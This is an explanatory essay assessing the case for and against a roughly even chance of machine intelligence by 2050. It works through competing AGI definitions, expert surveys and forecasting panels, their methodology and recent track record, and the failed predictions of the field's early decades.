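# Whether machine intelligence will arrive by 2050: the case for and against a roughly even chance

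## What the claim says and what would settle it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, translating, diagnosing illness and writing programs. For most of the field's history, each system was good at one such task and useless at others, so a chess program could not draft a contract. Machine intelligence would be the ability of machines to do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. It is more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though different authors set quite different standards for what counts as AGI.

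The exact claim is that machine intelligence has about a fifty percent chance, or better, of existing on or before 31 December 2050, a little over twenty-four years from October 2026. The idea of a roughly even chance around mid-century is more than a decade old. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts whose median answer was a one-in-two chance around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075.

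The word "intellectual" excludes plumbing and nursing from the threshold, and "nearly all" allows a few exceptions. "Skilled people" sets the bar at the competent practitioner, above the average adult and below the genius. The claim is about whether such a machine exists, so one in a single laboratory would count even if no firm used it yet. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander separates existence from use with what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives even odds that the gap is shorter than ten years. On that view, machine intelligence could exist in 2050 while people still did most office work.

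### What a fifty percent forecast means

Someone who gives machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 is usually understood to mean that an even-money bet on it is equally good from either side. The 50% can't refer to how often the event happens over many trials, as it can for a coin, because the years to 2050 will happen only once.

Neither outcome can show that a forecast of roughly 50% was wrong. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, whereas a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The outcome does help to choose between rival forecasts, but one outcome can be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose one person says 50% and another says 5%. If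 machine intelligence arrives by 2050, the first person gave that outcome ten times the probability that the second did, which is strong evidence for the 50% forecast. If it does not arrive, the evidence favours the 5% forecast, but only by 95 to 50, less than two to one.

A better test would be the forecaster's record over many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 50% chance, about half of them happen. But hardly any such record exists for this subject. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Shorter-range questions about AI help less than their number suggests, because their answers tend to move together. If progress is fast, a dozen of them may resolve "yes" at once. *Comparing forecasting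 track records for AI benchmarking* makes this point about tournaments on a single topic, where treating the questions as independent overstates the significance of the result. A good record in other fields is also weak evidence. Superforecasters have unusually good records on political and economic questions, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, finds limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields or distant dates. For now, we can judge the forecast mostly by the reasoning behind it.

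Forecasters commonly give a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his median year is 2034, and he thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it. Anyone whose median year is 2050 or earlier accepts the claim. For a group, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for instance, averages them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, warns that both fitting and combining the curves depend on the analyst's judgement.

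A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if something else happens, and readers easily mistake it for a plain one. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the headline year for experts is 2050. But that year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, to which the median expert gave 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the plain chance by 2050 is nearer two in five than one in two. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians from two separate questions.)

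### Five definitions in use

Forecasts of "AGI" or its cousins rest on at least five definitions that differ enough to change the answer.

Two come from a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, borrowed the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from Müller and Bostrom but defined it more strictly. The older definition required a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human, while the newer one requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also asked respondents to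 assume that science continues without major disruption, so every HLMI date is a conditional forecast.

Other respondents in the same surveys answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should be nearly the same event as HLMI, yet respondents place it decades later. In the latest round, the forecasts were 2098 for full automation and 2042 for HLMI, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may take automation to mean that employers have adopted the machines, contrary to the question's wording. Sarma and colleagues make the second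 mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, uses a definition closer to the claim. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same forecasts is stricter, replacing the 90th percentile with "top human performance".) METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has used a similar standard without the cost limit. It requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

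The last two belong to Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points, and their names are easy to confuse. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the easier one; the site has since changed its title to "weakly general AI". A single software system has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would manage easily:

- convince judges in a Turing test, where they try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of a particular prize;
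- score 90% on sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The clause about training on fewer than ten exams shows how a definition can test something other than what people care about. A model trained on much of the public web has very likely been trained on more SAT exams than that, so it could fail this requirement even if it can solve much harder math problems.

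The tests for "general" AI are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, lists a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask the machine, a robot assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, and high scores on two benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. One of these two covers questions from many fields of expertise, and the other covers programming problems. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often reach the top of the scale within two years of a benchmark's release, and that test questions have leaked into training data.

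| Definition | Standard | Physical work? | Cost limit? | Originality? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than workers at every task | Yes, by the wording | Cheaper than people | Implied: research and art are tasks | No procedure |
| Full automation of labour | Better than workers in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than people | Implied, as above | No procedure |
| The expert panel's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in each occupation | No | At most five times human labour | Implied in part | Agreement of more than half the panel |
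| "Weakly general" AI | Four tests, easy for a typical graduate | No | None | No test | Demonstration or credible claim by the developers; three judges if people dispute it |
| "General" AI | Four tests that some people can pass | One assembly task | None | No direct test | Demonstration, credible claim by the developers, or a vote of three judges |

The probability of a harder event is a lower bound on the probability of the claim. Machines that met the definition of HLMI or of full automation of labour would also meet the claim's threshold, because "every" includes "nearly all". So the chance of either by 2050 cannot be higher than the chance of machine intelligence by 2050, and a late date for full automation of labour, taken alone, is not evidence against the claim. The forecast for the panel's AGI is also close to a lower bound, though a reader who takes "nearly all" to mean 98% would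 find its 90% threshold too loose. "Weakly general" AI is easier than the claim, so its forecast is an upper bound, but one so high that it constrains very little. "General" AI provides neither bound, since the robot requirement makes it harder than the claim and the exam-like tests make it easier.

No definition in the table tests originality separately. This hardly matters for the first two, because a machine that beat scientists and novelists at every task would have to be original wherever they are. The panel's definition leaves a gap, because a system may fail a tenth of each job's tasks, and for a researcher those could be the tasks that require new ideas. A machine could meet the Metaculus criteria with no originality at all. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still qualify.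 The claim itself includes originality, since finding new results and new ideas is a large part of what skilled people do in science, mathematics and the arts.

Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, reach very different conclusions about when machine intelligence will arrive.

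### Possible, likely by 2050, and by today's methods

People arguing about machine intelligence often conflate three claims: that it is possible someday, that it is likely by 2050, and that today's methods will produce it. To assess the third, a reader needs to know roughly what those methods are.

The leading systems are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To predict well across a vast body of writing, a model has to learn grammar, facts and much about how arguments are made. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.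 This suits mathematics problems with known answers and programs that can be tested, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt was good.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six operations per parameter per piece of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters like this measure because they can count and project it, which they cannot do with ideas.

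Someone who thinks machine intelligence is likely by 2050 must also think it is possible, but need not think today's methods are enough, since they may expect better ones in the 2030s. Today's methods could also be enough in principle and still not produce machine intelligence by 2050, because they might need hardware that will not exist until 2070.

Researchers hold these beliefs in different combinations. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. Only 3.9% called AGI impossible. About 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it exists already or will come within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. A proof that language models can never be original would refute the claim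 about today's methods, but it would weaken the claim about 2050 only if we also assumed that nobody will make the needed breakthrough in the next twenty-four years.

The case for the claim starts with the argument that brains are physical things that do intellectual work, so a machine could do it too. Computers already have about as much processing power as the brain seems to use, or will have it well before 2050. AI systems have become more capable with more compute and better methods, and a quarter of a century leaves a lot of time for further progress. If an ingredient is missing, many capable people have the means and motive to look for it, and machines that can do part of AI research will speed up the search. The people who know the technology best tend to give dates not far from 2050. Any one of these arguments may fail, but most of them would have to fail together for the chance to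 fall well below one half.

The sceptic replies that people have been predicting machine intelligence with similar confidence since the field began, and it has not arrived. The measured progress is on tasks that someone has already defined and can grade, but much of the best intellectual work lies in deciding what to ask. On this view, machines lack creative curiosity, the habit of choosing one's own questions because of what the answers would teach. They also lack originality, which means making something valuable that is new to everyone. Training on human writing teaches a system to rearrange that writing, and rewarding known answers does not teach it to ask a question nobody has asked. Nobody understands how people do this, so the sceptic concludes that more compute will not give machines the ability and that trends in other skills cannot predict when they will have it. War, regulation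 or a shortage of chips or electricity could also delay machine intelligence past 2050, even if the sceptic is wrong about curiosity.

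## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say about 2050

The headline date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2042. Analysts calculated this date from a few numbers that each respondent supplied, and both the method of calculation and the wording of the questions can shift it by decades.

### From three answers to a date

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two forms. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimate the probability that the event happens within each. Each respondent thus supplies three points on a curve of probability against time.

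The analysts fit a gamma curve, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, to each person's three stated probabilities. The curve is determined by a shape k and a scale θ. The chance of arrival around t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). A larger k means a slower start, and a larger θ stretches the curve over more years. The analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the stated probabilities, then average everyone's curves year by year.

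Adamczewski lists the median answers of the respondents who had to name years in the October 2023 survey: a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.7 years passes close to all three points, at 10%, 51% and 89%. For a hypothetical respondent who gave all three median answers, the curve implies a chance of about 65% by the end of 2050, 27 years after the survey. That figure is a fairly safe interpolation between the 20-year and 50-year answers, not one the respondent would have stated.

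Suppose a colleague gave the median answers of the respondents who were asked for probabilities: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. No gamma curve fits these well, but one of the closer ones gives 13%, 26% and 50%, and about 36% by the end of 2050. The average of 65% and 36% is about 50%, so a survey of these two people would have a median year of 2050. The real survey had 1,714 answers about HLMI, and Grace and colleagues averaged the curves to get 2047.

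The researchers average probabilities rather than years because a few extreme answers would otherwise determine the result. In the raw answers about full automation of labour, Adamczewski found that the median respondent expected an even chance in 70 years, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

He also criticized the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and the usual fitting method sometimes ignores one of them. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, however, the combined forecast hardly changed.

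Merging two of the survey's questions matters far more. HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same event, so Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, giving them equal weight. He also took the median respondent at each year instead of the average, which he says makes little difference to the median year. The combined answers for 2023 gave a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073, whereas HLMI alone reached 50% by 2047. Nearly all of those extra 26 years must come from including the full automation question, which asks about occupations. He merged the answers because people repeat whichever figure they like. Of seven academic articles he found that quoted either result, six gave only the HLMI date.

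### Results since 1973

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest of four surveys with nearly the same questions. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table compares them with Donald Michie's 1973 poll of computer scientists, the poll by Müller and Bostrom, and a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. It also includes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The last rows are the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus.

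| Source | When asked | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | Published 1973 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | Split between about 20 years, 50 years and longer |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 experts | Most human professions, at a typical human's level | 50% around 2040 to 2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI; all occupations | 50% by 2061; by 2136 |
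| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 researchers | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 34% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI; all occupations | 50% by 2060; by 2164 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | Bostrom says that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050; 45.5% by 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI; all occupations | 50% by 2047; by 2116 |
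| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI; all occupations | 50% by 2042; by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts on its panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 (worked out below) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "General" AI | 50% by October 2032 |

Small differences between these dates mean little. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 as that year's HLMI forecast. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the forecast to 2060, even though the survey answers were the same.

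The HLMI date moved the most, coming 19 years closer in eight years. Thirteen of those years came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in respondents is unlikely to have caused this drop. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

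The fall is puzzling because forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel, and the forecast dates for these moved one year earlier on average. Respondents already expected many of the tasks within a few years, so those dates could not have fallen by 13 years. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would soon be able to do. This could reflect excitement, or it could be a sensible response to ChatGPT, since a system that can talk about almost anything is evidence about AI's generality in a way that progress on a single task is not.

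The trend is weak evidence that the next survey will give a date in the 2030s. There are only four surveys, one jump accounts for most of the change, and the date for all occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier. If respondents could foresee an earlier date in the next survey, they would have reason to give it now. A better reason to think the 2042 figure is out of date is that its respondents answered in December 2024 and could not take the following two years into account.

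### How far the wording moves the answer

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two question forms at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. The choice of form is therefore enough to put the median researcher's date before or after 2050. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form is more accurate and weight both equally. That is reasonable, but it means the combined estimate of 2047 depends partly on that decision.

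The same thing happens with narrower questions. Adamczewski shows that when respondents were asked for probabilities that machines would replace retail salespeople, their median answer was 50% by 2043. Among those asked for years instead, about 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year. Wording seems to affect these dates more than it affects estimates of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of that question produced similar medians in 2023, mostly 5% and in one case 10%.

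The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger, at 56 years in the December 2024 survey. The two dates cannot both be right, but different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile them.

Survey answers suggest that the late date reflects doubts about intellectual work as well as about robots. The date would hardly matter to the claim if people were just picturing physical work when they heard "occupation". But respondents were also asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories, and the most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. The sciences came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49 and the arts and media with 39. Apart from healthcare, these are mostly intellectual occupations, and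 several depend heavily on new ideas. Some AI researchers, though, may just have been naming their own line of work.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents asked about occupations started by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would take especially long to automate, and finally gave a date for all jobs. The earlier questions may have led them to think harder and answer better, or they may still have had one difficult example in mind. We can't tell from the survey data which explanation is right.

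In the 2023 results, the chance by 2050 is a little over 50% based on the HLMI question and about 20% based on the question about occupations. Both figures are lower bounds for the claim. Trusting the answers about occupations therefore implies a chance of machine intelligence by 2050 somewhat above 20%. How far above depends on how many of the jobs expected to be automated late are in that group because of their intellectual content.

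### Who answers, and on what condition

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied (about 10%), and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed those invited by mistake. People who find the future of AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to open such an email, and they may also expect machine intelligence sooner.

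Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers had replied to the 2023 survey more often than others, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests that the sample doesn't heavily over-represent particular groups. Within each group, however, researchers who expect machine intelligence sooner may have been more likely to reply. The survey can't rule this out, because most of the researchers invited didn't reply and their views are unknown.

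Another bias probably works the other way. The sample includes few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Their leaders expect much faster progress than the median outside expert does. If their staff do too, a fuller sample would give an earlier date. People at these companies also know of results outsiders have not yet seen, though they have a financial and reputational stake in success.

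In the 2023 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. No technical fact obviously explains the gap.

Grace and colleagues also point out that publishing in machine learning does not train people to forecast. Respondents were also poor at judging how much they differed from one another. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". Yet in Adamczewski's merged results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%, though part of that spread comes from differences in question wording. Opinion is so divided that it is misleading to present the median as what "the experts" expect.

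The HLMI forecasts are also conditional on science continuing without disruption. The claim of a roughly even chance by 2050 has no such condition, so a war or a collapse that delayed machines past 2050 would count against it. Even a small correction for this can matter. If the 2023 respondents gave HLMI about a 52% chance by 2050 on that condition, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a disruption that rules it out by then, the unconditional chance is 0.9 × 52%, or about 47%. The question about full automation of labour did not assume undisrupted science either, which may explain a little of the gap between the two dates, but respondents would have to believe catastrophe was nearly certain for this to explain 56 years of it.

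### The 2026 panel and the forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The institute also surveys superforecasters. Because it returns to the same people, changes in the answers are not just due to changes in who replied.

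If more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80% chance of such agreement gives unconditional chances of 20%, about 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, a straight line between them puts the median year at about 2057.

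Multiplying the medians gives only a rough estimate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. On a panel of three, for example, Ana might give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. Ben might give 60% and 50%, and Chloe 95% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as on the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the three people's own chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 30% and 76%, so the median is 30%. If Ana instead gives 80% and 80%, Ben 95% and 50%, and Chloe 60% and 20%, the medians for the two questions stay the same, but the median chance by 2050 rises to 47.5%. Calculating the real panel's median chance by 2050 would therefore require its members' individual answers, not just the two published medians.

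The forecast is also about a panel vote on whether AGI exists. Most of the panel might not agree that it does until a year or two after it arrives, especially if the system has to be on sale and affordable, so 40% is a slightly low estimate of the chance that machine intelligence exists by 2050.

Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average expert as giving a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress in a forecast for 2030. After a critic objected, it revised *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would say this scenario came closest to the truth. Someone could be certain of that 23% and still give almost no chance to most of the panel choosing the scenario. The AGI question is safer because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees.

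Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80% before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2050 is a little above 40%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 20.5%, less than half the experts' figure. The people and definitions differ, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, superforecasters were the most doubtful group in 2022 and were no more doubtful than the experts by 2026.

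Forecasters on open platforms give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and models that project from computing power now centre on the 2030s. In July 2026, the median date on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for "general" AI. Anyone can join, so the forecasters may be people already convinced that AI is moving fast. A system could also pass the tests in either definition without being able to do a scientist's job, so a 2032 date is compatible with almost any view about 2050.

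Some researchers think AGI already exists. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of the 103 respondents said so, according to Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. "A wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "nearly all", which probably explains much of the difference from the institute's panel.

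### How recent forecasts have scored

Nobody can check forecasts for 2050 yet, but many of the people who made them also made predictions that can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions from roughly the previous eighteen months with what happened. Todd is on the institute's panel and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. But he publishes his own wrong predictions, and the institute's reports support his main finding.

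| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
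| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. METR's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

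Experts greatly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. (Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly because the problems on the platform change.) The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

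Todd suggests two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a system's score doubles in a given time while it is still low, the pace that produces a trivial-looking rise from 2% to 4% will also take it from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same gain in percentage points will predict only 12%.

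His largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 also gave forecasts for this that now appear decades too late, although mathematicians have not yet checked the most important result.

Other forecasts were too fast. Leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly according to Todd, who says that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures, has AGI arriving within a few years. The group estimates that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of the year may have been too high.

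Forecasts from 2016 also seem to have been too early. The AI Impacts survey that year asked about 18 milestones that later surveys repeated, and Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 researchers had moved 15 of the dates later and only three earlier. A sceptic can fairly say that researchers began underestimating AI only recently, since between 2016 and 2023 they more often found that a task was harder than they had thought.

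### Whether the recent record bears on 2050

Most of the misses have the same cause. Anyone who expected the faster pace of 2024 to fade would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Someone who doubts that machines will learn to choose good problems for themselves could have made all of these errors and could still be right about that.

Experts' forecasts of GDP and employment were roughly correct, even though systems improved much faster than they expected. Slow adoption could explain this, in which case it has no bearing on whether machine intelligence will exist by 2050. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks measure a narrower ability than the one that makes skilled people productive. Customers are paying far more for these systems than forecasters expected, which is evidence against the second explanation, though they may be paying for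 help with parts of jobs.

Even so, the surprises should move most people somewhat towards earlier dates, because fast progress now is more likely if machine intelligence will arrive by 2050 than if it won't. How far they should move depends on how much more likely it is. Someone who gives a 40% chance has odds of two to three. If the recent surprises are one and a half times as likely given arrival by 2050, the odds become even and the chance rises to 50%. A ratio of one and a half is modest, but a sceptic who thinks benchmarks don't measure originality could reasonably choose a ratio closer to one.

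Anyone who starts from the panel's 40% also risks counting the same evidence twice. The panellists answered in April and May 2026, when the programming results and a FrontierMath score of 40% were already available. Their answers leave out only later surprises, such as the rise in the FrontierMath score to 94% in September. Earlier surprises had changed their longer-range views little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

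## What the field's history of failure implies

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, but several of the field's founders were far too optimistic. They predicted machine intelligence, or something close to it, within a generation. Sceptics conclude that anyone who expects it by 2050 is repeating the mistake. The strength of this argument depends on what the founders actually predicted, and on how much seventy years without success should lower estimates of the chance of success in the next twenty-four.

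### The early predictions

The table lists the best-known early predictions. Turing's is Armstrong and Sotala's summary from *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The others come from Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old forecasts to read them in context.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A computer will pass as human in his imitation game 30% of the time | 2000 |
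| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Machines will handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | "in a visible future" |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | "within twenty years" (1980) |
| Marvin Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
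| Good | 1962 | Machines will tackle the most difficult problems of science | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation" |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | "c. 1994 ± 10" |

Some of these failures are worse than others. Turing predicted that a program would fool three judges in ten at the imitation game, the original form of the Turing test. Such a program could still be useless as an engineer, so he predicted much less than machine intelligence. Simon's "visible future" has no date, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* finds that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. But in the same talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years,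 and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 prediction. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But comparative advantage only determines which jobs are most efficient to leave to people, and people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon's prediction about what machines would be able to do in 1980 was still wrong.

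Good's date kept receding. In 1962 he put the event 16 years away, and in 1970 he put it 24 years away.

The most notorious prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong and exaggerates the abilities of a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor. By 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

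Not all of the optimists' colleagues agreed with them. In the poll Michie published in 1973, 27% of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 50. The remaining 42% correctly expected it to take longer than 50 years.

Disappointment led to AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had serious limits, and research on neural networks then lost nearly all its funding. In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities.

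Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow subject. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before a second winter followed. Muehlhauser believes the excitement of that decade was mainly about useful narrow products. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of machine intelligence made between 1971 and 1992. The boldest forecasts came in the field's first fifteen years or so, and most researchers then became wary, so people have not predicted machine intelligence with similar confidence throughout the field's history.

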